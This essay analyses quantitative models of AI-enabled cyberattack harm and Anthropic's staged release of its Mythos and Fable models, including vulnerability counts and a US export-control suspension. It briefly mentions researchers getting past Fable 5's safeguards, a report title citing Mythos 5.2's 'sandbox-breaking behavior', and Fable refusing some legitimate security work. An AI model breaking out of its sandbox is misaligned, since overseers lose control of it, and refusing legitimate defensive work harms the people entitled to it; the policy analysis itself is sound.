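The safety policies of leading AI developers mostly set test thresholds for dangerous abilities and add safeguards if a model crosses them, without estimating the harm that could result. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published two papers that try to estimate that harm in dollars from test scores. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI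 Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists this work among the few publications that provide the field's methods.

### The formula for marginal risk

For a given kind of attack, the expected yearly harm is

$$H = N \times A \times p \times D.$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ is how many attempts each makes in a year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the damage per success. Researchers calculate $H$ once for attackers who have AI and once for attackers who don't. The difference is the marginal risk:

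$$\Delta H = H_{\text{with AI}} - H_{\text{without AI}}.$$

Counting attackers and attempts separately is useful because AI can affect them differently. It may draw in people who previously lacked the skill to attack, and it may let existing groups attack more often.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Groups | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly harm |
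|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 10 | 2% | $1 million | $20 million |
| AI improves skill | 100 | 10 | 3% | $1 million | $30 million |
| AI doubles attempts | 100 | 20 | 2% | $1 million | $40 million |
| AI does both | 100 | 20 | 3% | $1 million | $60 million |

If 2% of attempted attacks succeed, doubling the number of attempts adds twice as much harm as raising the success rate to 3%. So an AI that only saves attackers labour could do more damage than one that makes them noticeably better at hacking. Most tests of hacking ability measure skill. If a developer halved the price of a model without improving it, attackers could afford more attempts, but the model's test scores would stay the same.

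Together, the two changes add $40 million, more than the $30 million total if each happened alone, because the extra attempts also succeed more often. Murray and colleagues use logarithms to divide the increase between the two changes. Harm triples in the example, so doubling the attempts accounts for $\log 2 / \log 3$, or 63%, of the increase, and the higher success rate accounts for the other 37%.

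### From a scenario to a number

A scenario in these models combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The categories in the method paper allow 560 combinations. The researchers chose nine, favouring attacks that have been common and realistic. They range from phishing emails sent by an amateur to the theft of weapons designs by a state's best hackers. The others include data theft, ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and sabotage of electricity companies.

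The researchers also left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. The nine scenarios therefore don't represent cyberattacks in general, and finding that AI increases harm in most of them is less informative than the same finding would be for a random selection.

They then split each attack into steps using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so

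$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n,$$

where each term is the chance of completing a step once the previous ones have succeeded. For ransomware against a small company, nine steps have most likely values between 50% and 90%, which multiply to 6.4%. As on AISI's ranges, small improvements at each step add up. If AI made each of the nine 5% likelier to succeed, the chance of completing the attack would rise by 55%, to nearly 10%.

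The estimate without AI comes from police and government reports, security companies' data and surveys, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. Murray and colleagues assume ten ransomware groups that each make 200 attempts a year against small companies. A success costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery, not ransom. This gives

$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million a year}.$$

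As a check, they scaled up the ransom payments in this scenario to the whole ransomware trade and got about $600 million a year, compared with $813 million in recorded payments in 2024. That is a good match for a calculation with so many assumptions, but it supports only the estimate without AI.

In another check, the researchers altered three of the twelve probabilities in a model, wrote false justifications for them, and sent the model to an expert reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This shows the reviewer was paying attention, but the check involved only one reviewer, and large errors are easier to catch than small ones.

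To account for AI, the researchers used two public sets of tests: Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how likely a group with full access to an AI would be to complete a given step of the attack if a particular task were the hardest the AI could reliably do. They repeated the question for harder tasks to link higher test scores to higher estimated chances of success. Experts estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage in the same way.

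Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those limits. They then discussed and revised their answers. One scenario required 50 such estimates from each expert, so the researchers collected them only for ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

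The last step, called Monte Carlo simulation, estimates how widely the total could vary given the experts' uncertainty about each factor. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get one possible total. It repeats this many thousands of times.

### What the nine models found

The researchers ran the models for two levels of AI. One was the best AI of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench. The other was a hypothetical AI that reliably solves every task in both sets of tests. For ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts' estimates produced these yearly losses:

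| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Solves every test task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

With the AI available in October 2025, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely value is almost the same as the $102 million estimated without AI, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses rather than from a simulation.

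AISI's later results suggest that the second row better describes the strongest models in late 2026. If so, the risk models, like AISI's time horizon, stop being informative once an AI solves every task.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs. Expected harm fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might mislead or hinder attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, which lowered the average. If this can make harm appear to fall, it could also distort the smaller increases.

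None of the four factors in the formula explained most of the change across the nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts predicted that police attention and a lack of infrastructure would limit how often groups attacked. The invented example is possible under the formula, but the modelling suggests that other factors matter more in practice than attempts per attacker.

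Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt the models' estimates of how many attacks will be attempted. In the ransomware scenario, even with an AI that solves every task, the 95th percentile is about 710 attempts per group per year. The hacker whose agents attacked more than 1,200 websites in autumn 2026 exceeded that in a few weeks. The comparison is loose, because a ransomware attempt involves more work than trying to break into a website. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which includes its own risk model, makes the related point that when agents work without people, the number of attacks may depend on what AI can do rather than on the number of attackers.

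The models show no consistent pattern in whether AI helps novices or experts more. They also do not clearly show ransomware groups moving on to bigger victims. AI increased the estimated number of groups attacking small companies but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. Murray and colleagues describe all these results as illustrative and advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

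### Expert guesses carry the result

No data directly link Cybench scores to the number of ransomware attacks, so estimates of AI's effect rest almost entirely on judgement. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the human experts' increase in harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the formula multiplies its factors. If one estimator's figures for attackers and damage are both 70% below another's, the total is about one-eleventh as large.

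The human answers had problems too. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that estimate. Another gave the same answer no matter how difficult the test task was. Some experts appropriately gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, but others hardly widened theirs.

The tests are also a poor match for some of the steps. Neither set includes social engineering, which means tricking people, so the models' link between test scores and harm is weakest for phishing, the scenario with the largest estimated increase from AI. The researchers used Cybench for ransom negotiations because it has cryptography tasks, but they admitted that neither set of tests was ideal.

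Better inputs are scarce partly because the field has no widely accepted framework for measuring AI's cyber abilities, according to the National Academies consultation. Generative AI also has no clear guarantees about its behaviour, according to the same consultation, so even a careful test gives only a probability that a model will do the same thing again. This uncertainty makes it harder for officials to judge how strongly to respond.

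*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. It says that risk modelling for frontier AI is at an early stage and that the limits of expert judgement are still underexplored. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI worked on this paper and on both risk-modelling papers, so its view is not entirely independent.

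Murray and colleagues reply that vague words hide uncertainty even more than numbers do. Two experts can agree that AI "significantly" increases the threat when one means by 20% and the other means tenfold. If they write down numbers for each step, they can see whether they disagree about the number of criminals or the cost of recovery, and look for evidence on that point. This is a good reason to build such models, but it does little to show that their current totals are reliable.

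### Defenders and safeguards are missing

In the nine models, attackers gain AI while defenders stay much as they were. Suppose instead that attackers in the invented example use AI heavily and double their attempts, but AI also helps defenders enough that only 1% of attempts succeed. Expected harm is then $20 million, the same as without AI.

Murray and colleagues left out defenders' use of AI because they expect attackers to adopt it faster. The National Academies consultation also gives attackers the near-term advantage, and notes that defenders have to protect every system all the time against attackers who need only one way in.

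The long-run view in the same consultation is more hopeful, because defenders can see their own systems in a way that attackers can't. AI could use that access to find and repair flaws continuously. In Galvin (2026), *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, co-author Paul England calls the longer-term outlook "cautiously optimistic". The consultation doesn't quantify either advantage and, by its own description, contains no formal findings or recommendations. It is therefore expert opinion, much like the estimates in the risk models.

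Experts surveyed by Potter and colleagues in 2025 expected, on average, that the balance would favour attackers by 31.7% within two years, 12.8% within five and 0.46% within ten. Only 34 people completed the survey, and the researchers recruited them through their own professional networks, so the direction of the forecast is more useful than the exact figures.

If attackers' advantage is temporary, leaving out defenders affects estimates of next year's losses less than estimates for 2035. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also sets the benefit of AI for defence to zero, so it describes its estimate of harm as an upper bound. But the paper acknowledges that its model may underestimate the number of attacks, in which case the true harm could exceed that bound.

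The nine models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI. Murray and colleagues say they could add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past a developer's safeguards, but they omitted it because determined attackers could still get past most safeguards. This is a serious gap for the cyber argument. Refusals, account bans and restricted releases reduce harm mainly by denying access, so the models can't yet support the premise that safety work lowers the harm.

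To apply such a factor to the invented example, suppose safeguards block 50 of the 100 groups from using AI. Those 50 cause $10 million of harm a year and the other 50 cause $30 million, for a total of $40 million instead of $60 million, so the safeguards prevent $20 million of harm a year. If the blocked groups switch to an open-weight model that doubles their attempts but doesn't improve their skill, they cause $20 million of harm, and the safeguards prevent only $10 million.

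### Rare, very large losses

Average harm can depend mostly on rare events. In the example without AI, 1,000 attempts produce 20 successes a year, each costing $1 million. Suppose that one success in 2,000 instead spreads out of control and costs $10 billion, roughly the damage from NotPetya. Such an attack would happen about once a century but add $100 million to the expected yearly harm, five times as much as all the ordinary attacks. If AI doubled the odds of such an attack, expected harm would rise by another $100 million a year, but the increase would probably not appear in records of losses for decades.

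Both SaferAI papers acknowledge that their method handles extreme attacks badly. Experts give a range for the average damage per attack, and people find it hard to include an extreme case in that average when they have never seen one. The method therefore probably underestimates harm when a few attacks can cause enormous damage. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these cases separately. They also note that a crime that succeeds more often is likely to attract more criminals, which the models don't account for.

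The nine scenarios favour attacks that have been common in the past, so they can also miss large losses. The $6.3 billion Binance theft, for example, doesn't closely match any of them. Adding up the nine totals wouldn't give the total harm from AI-enabled attacks, and Murray and colleagues don't claim that it would.

### What would count against the models

According to the method paper, if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses show no effect, that would be strong evidence against the model, and researchers should review its estimates. A tenfold increase in ransom payments, from $813 million to more than $8 billion, would be hard to miss. Smaller effects are much harder to detect. In surveys by the security company Sophos, which the researchers used for their estimates, one average of ransom payments rose 2.6-fold in a year and another fell by half the next. With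 changes that large, a 50% increase caused by AI could easily go unnoticed.

The wide ranges also make the models harder to test. The estimate for the AI of October 2025 would be consistent with yearly ransomware losses at small companies of either $20 million or $1.5 billion. As with national incident counts, flat total losses could mean that defenders improved, not that AI failed to help attackers.

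Data on each part of the formula would be more informative. Insurance claims could show whether the damage per successful attack is changing. Attempts are harder to count because targets often don't notice or report failed ones, and criminals don't publish them. Records from attackers' servers can fill some of the gap.

Uplift studies would measure AI's effect more directly, but they are expensive, and nobody can realistically run one with a state's best hackers attacking a weapons manufacturer. For individual steps, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends tests on cyber ranges alongside expert estimates and evidence from past attacks. Ranges with active defenders would be especially useful because they could replace some of the guesses about how much AI helps against a company that responds to the attack.

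Researchers could also compare how fast losses grow at small and large companies. The SaferAI models predict that AI helps ransomware groups much more against small companies. A police crackdown or a change in reporting rules would probably affect losses at both, so faster growth at small companies would be better evidence for the models than a rise in total losses. If losses at large companies grew just as fast, the models would be wrong about which companies AI puts at risk, even if the total rose as predicted.

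## Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted release

SaferAI's risk models can't be used to estimate how much harm a restricted release prevents, because they leave out developers' safeguards and defenders' use of AI. Anthropic tried such a release in April 2026 with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and write exploits for many of them without human help. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's 7 April announcement, described a plan to withhold the model from the public and give it to selected defenders, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

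The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

Anthropic said it restricted the release because of the risk of cyberattacks. It expected other developers to build comparable models soon, and feared severe effects on economies, public safety and national security if attackers got hold of them. Someone who rejects extinction scenarios can judge the decision on those grounds alone.

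### From fifty partners to three tiers

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. The company expected many rivals to have models at the level of Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, far more than it could vet one at a time.

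A general release followed a week later, nine weeks after the original announcement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two versions of the same model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but if a request touched on a risky subject, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic removed some of these safeguards from Mythos 5 and gave it to a small group of defenders. A US government order suspended access to both later in June.

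The speed of this release is a little surprising, because on 2 June Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. It said the difficulty was making them both strong and precise. Anthropic gave up some precision in Fable 5. One of its managers told the news site Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable would refuse some legitimate security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

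In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 inside products that return only a defensive result. A company can use these products to scan its own code and get a list of flaws with suggested patches, but its staff can't ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model.

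In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced the earlier arrangements with three tiers of direct access. The conditions below come from Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
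| Red Team | Authorised test attacks and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, after a review with the US government | Up to 25 |

Anthropic aims to answer applications for the lowest tier in two days and for the middle tier in two weeks. Members generally have to let the company keep their data so it can look for misuse.

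The current versions date from 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division, with Fable available to everyone and Mythos to organisations that apply to use it for cybersecurity or biomedical work. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than its predecessor in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks can't confirm that, because Fable could be letting through more harmless requests or more harmful ones.

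By November, then, anyone could use the underlying model, and Anthropic mainly restricted what they could do with it.

### What the defenders found

In April, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could check very few of them. The announcement gave three examples, all of which developers had already patched: a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, and a group of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers.

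For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a written description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that it produces the same hash. A match proves that Anthropic had the description when it published the hash, but it is not evidence that the flaw was real or serious.

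The clearest early result came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. According to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla's tests of Mythos Preview led to 271 security fixes in Firefox 150, more than ten times the number of flaws it had found in Firefox 148 using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, a marketing page, puts the 271 fixes at more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average. The two models weren't compared under controlled conditions, and Mozilla may have searched longer or more skilfully the second time. But the fixes are useful however much of the increase was due to the newer model, and they reached most users quickly because Firefox installs updates automatically by default.

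Anthropic's totals for its partners are much larger and harder to check. By 22 May, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. By the end of July, they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. In total, more than 33,000 of these flaws were rated high or critical. The partners' figures come from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, though nobody outside the programme can test that estimate.

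The open-source scans leave a better public record, because Anthropic reports those flaws to volunteers and companies outside its control and publishes a running count. These are the totals from the day the count first appeared, which Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on to a security mailing list, and from the November update of Anthropic's public dashboard (2026):

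| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers are known to have patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

In May, 88 of the 97 patched flaws had an entry in a public catalogue, so outsiders could trace fewer than 100 of the more than 23,000 findings. The November figures cover all Claude models, so they are a poor measure of what Mythos alone has done.

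The share of patched flaws doubled in five months, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over that period, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because patches lag behind reports and Anthropic misses some that maintainers release without an announcement.

### What the count of fixes leaves out

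VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, judged the same public record more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (Patrick Garrity, 2026) counted 217 entries that Anthropic had marked as fixed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had counted 202 two months earlier, so the total rose by 15 while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings.

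The 217 figure counts individual entries in Anthropic's ledger, while the dashboard's 629 covers every report for which Anthropic knows of a fix. Anthropic reveals the details of an entry only once its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference. Some coverage treated the lower number as the result of the whole programme. For example, the introduction to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) states that Glasswing led to only 217 fixes. That can't be right if Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in Firefox. The public ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products, as *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out.

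Companies seem to fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, using a model weaker than Mythos. Anthropic attributes the difference to open-source projects' reliance on volunteers, who have to receive a report, understand it and agree that the problem is real before they fix it. Several volunteers told the company in spring that they had too little time for this, and some asked it to slow down.

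The quality of the reports matters for the same reason. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 findings by November and judged 94.2% of them valid. Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. It also sent 3,225 reports, almost two-thirds of the total, without an outside check, in some cases because maintainers wanted them that way. VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service because they did not describe vulnerabilities. The maintainers had to read those 19 before rejecting them, which took time they could have spent on the other 15.

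Even a complete count of fixes would be a poor measure of harm prevented. VulnCheck found 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic, and it found evidence that attackers had exploited only two of them. The programme may have prevented little harm because the rest were of little use to attackers, or it may have worked as intended because maintainers fixed them in time.

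### How much better was Mythos than other models?

Some security experts thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Practitioners told Reuters that the fears were overstated, and Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier rejects the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, complains that almost nothing had been patched, and objects that Anthropic expects people to trust figures it won't explain in detail.

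Schneier had been milder in April. *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, which he wrote with Barath Raghavan and published on Schneier on Security, describes the model as a real but incremental step. They mention speculation that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers and used security as an excuse. But they think people overlook large changes that arrive in small steps. They argue that models from a year earlier might have found the same flaws, but models from five years earlier couldn't have.

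Other researchers tested whether Mythos was special by giving cheaper models the code containing some of the published flaws it had found. These models detected some of the same flaws. If attackers can get the same results from a cheap model, withholding Mythos does little to stop them.

The usual reply is that confirming a flaw is much easier than finding it. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, or self-contained pieces of code, and ten of them have a serious flaw. A model flags 90% of the flawed functions but also 5% of the sound ones. If researchers show it only the ten flawed functions, it flags nine and looks very accurate. On the whole program, it flags the same nine along with about 500 sound functions, so fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct, and someone would have to check them all. For comparison, reviewers checked 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos Preview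 had rated as serious, and found that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were serious.

This reply doesn't settle the matter, because an attacker could build software that runs a cheap model over every function and uses other tools to filter out false alarms. Riegler and colleagues showed how much a scaffold can help a very small model, though only with material they prepared by hand. To compare the models fairly, researchers would have to give each one the same unfamiliar code, tools and budget, then count both real flaws and false alarms.

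Schneier's unqualified claim that Mythos isn't better is also hard to support while Anthropic withholds the data he asks for. The public evidence points to a real but brief lead. GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network. That test measures whether a model can carry out an attack, but Schneier's complaint is about finding flaws, where he and Anthropic disagree less than it seems. Anthropic wrote in May that many publicly available models could find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but not the most sophisticated ones, and that they were worse at exploiting them.

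More recent results also suggest a modest lead. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws, compared with 81.3% for the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. Both models might have done worse on unpublished flaws. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. That is a meaningful advantage, but at least one other model found each of the remaining five in six.

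If the sceptics are right about this, the case for withholding Mythos is weaker, but the case for helping defenders quickly is stronger. Anthropic knew of thousands of flaws that it hadn't yet reported. VulnCheck warned in June that attackers might find and exploit some of them before Anthropic told the maintainers. This becomes more likely the more easily other models can find the same flaws.

### Offence, defence and equipment that nobody updates

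On the offence-defence balance, Sayash Kapoor compares Mythos with earlier automated bug-finding tools, which could also have helped attackers but ended up helping defenders.

There are good reasons to expect the same from AI. A developer can search for and fix flaws in a program before releasing it, while attackers have to wait for the release. The developer also has the source code, which attackers often lack, and one patch can protect every user who installs it. If a program has a limited number of serious flaws, repeated searches should eventually leave few behind. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, says each round of work with Claude has left "fewer, subtler bugs to find" in Firefox.

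But Grinstead also says that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. So next year's model may find flaws in a program where this year's found none, and defenders have to keep searching for as long as models keep improving. Mozilla can manage this because it can patch its browser and send the update to users within days.

Owners of equipment that rarely or never gets updates face a much bigger problem. Schneier and Raghavan sort systems by how easily people can confirm and patch their flaws. Phones, browsers and large internet services are easy to patch, while cars, electrical transformers, fridges and industrial machinery are hard or impossible to patch, even after someone finds the flaw. Schneier and Raghavan recommend putting such equipment behind tightly controlled firewalls. They expect that defenders will "probably" win eventually, after what may be a few years of constant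 hacks.

Finding more flaws can make old equipment less secure. Many of these devices contain the same open-source code as ordinary computers. A patch for that code alerts attackers to the flaw, who can then look for devices that will never receive the patch, such as a pump controller. Kapoor's comparison is therefore most convincing for software whose makers can update it remotely.

Many owners who could install updates do so slowly, and IAPS's policy paper *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that many systems go unpatched for months or years. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that even if Anthropic gave most water utilities and hospital networks the model, they couldn't act quickly on the flaws it found because they can't afford security staff. The benefit to them depends mostly on whether their suppliers use the model.

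Anthropic also plans to give maintainers less time to fix serious flaws before it publishes them. They have usually had 90 days, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that this will fall to 30 days in January 2027. A shorter period makes sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaws within weeks, but it could do harm if volunteers can't keep up, because Anthropic would then be publishing flaws that still have no patch.

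### What the head start was worth

Defenders had access to Mythos Preview for 63 days, counting from its announcement, before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. In May, Anthropic said that a serious open-source flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and in Verizon's data, organisations take a median of 43 days to install a patch fully. Together that is 57 days, so if a partner reported a flaw on the first day, about half of the affected organisations might have been safe by 9 June. If the partner reported it ten days later, most would still have been exposed. This estimate is rough because it adds an average to a median, but it suggests that defenders could finish only a small part of the work in nine weeks.

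As of 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic released Fable 5 18 days later. Steve Newman's proposal for staged release would have required it to wait until maintainers had patched the flaws. After the release, the public's protection depended on the safeguards that kept Fable from helping attackers.

Those safeguards may be working, since none of the cyberattacks in Anthropic's September misuse report involved Fable or Mythos. But attackers may have chosen other models because they were cheaper or less closely monitored.

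The restrictions put some defenders at a disadvantage. Organisations spent the two months after the April announcement lobbying for access, according to Axios, and those without it had to defend themselves with weaker tools. Fortune (2026) objected that a single company was in effect deciding who could use one of the most advanced hacking tools ever built. The October tiers clarified the rules and opened the lowest tier to individuals, but Anthropic still makes most of the decisions. When it announced Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

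Anthropic's spending also favoured finding flaws over fixing them. It offered 25 times as much in credits as in cash, and the $35 million fund it launched in August for open-source security consists of credits too. Maintainers can use credits to have a model write patches, but someone still has to check that a patch is correct and won't break anything. An overworked volunteer may need a paid colleague more than another model. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, because finding flaws had become easier than dealing with them.

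Someone sceptical of extinction scenarios should still count the programme as useful safety work. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws before the general public could use a model of this class, and the partners probably fixed many more. The public had to wait nine weeks for a product. Preventing even one large attack would justify that delay, but the evidence can't show whether the head start did so, because nobody knows which of these flaws attackers would have found and used.

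The case for a longer delay is weaker. Another three months would mostly have helped organisations that can patch quickly, which had already gained the most. It would have done little for a water utility with no security staff, and OpenAI's customers would have had access to a comparable model in the meantime. A developer that wants to justify a longer restriction on cybersecurity grounds alone should be able to name the systems that will be safer at the end of it and show that someone is paying to fix them.

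## Export controls, open-weight models and the limits of restricting access

Anthropic itself chose who could use Mythos Preview. In June 2026, the US government restricted the next two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release.

### The June suspension

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

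The order was an "is-informed letter" from the Commerce Department, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the department relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations allow a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

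The order relied on doubtful readings of both powers. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet without receiving its code is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that authority. No one had previously used rules about particular countries' intelligence services to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

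On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, and some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, after 19 days without it.

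The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it got the same results from weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order kept nothing in the Amazon report from foreigners, because they could have got it from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but it also says that US government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the safeguards from before and after the order and considered both "extraordinarily strong".

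Officials can't know on the first day how serious a reported safeguard failure is, so a short pause for testing is defensible, but the order was a clumsy way to get one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

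There was also no agreed way to rate such a finding. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It is based on how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack that ability helps with, how much work an attack would still take, and how easily others could learn the method. Riegler and colleagues note that a finding scores zero if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result, which applies the idea of marginal risk to a single safeguard failure. Anthropic used the same argument to defend itself in June, which is a good reason for outsiders to help decide how to apply the scale.

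Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and prompt warning of serious failures. It also trained a stricter filter that blocks harmless coding requests more often, and CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 harder to use for defence.

### How far open-weight models trail

The government could end access to Fable 5 within hours because people use the model through services that Anthropic can switch off. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Restricting closed models can therefore keep an ability from attackers only until an open-weight model catches up.

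AISI measured the gap between open and closed models by finding the closed model that each open model roughly matched and counting the months between their release dates. It gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten runs on The Last Ones, its simulated company network. The two open models were GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

| Open model | Gap on short tasks | Gap on The Last Ones |
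|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months (matches Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex) | Just under 7 months (matches Claude Opus 4.5) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months (matches Claude Opus 4.5) | More than 7 months (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

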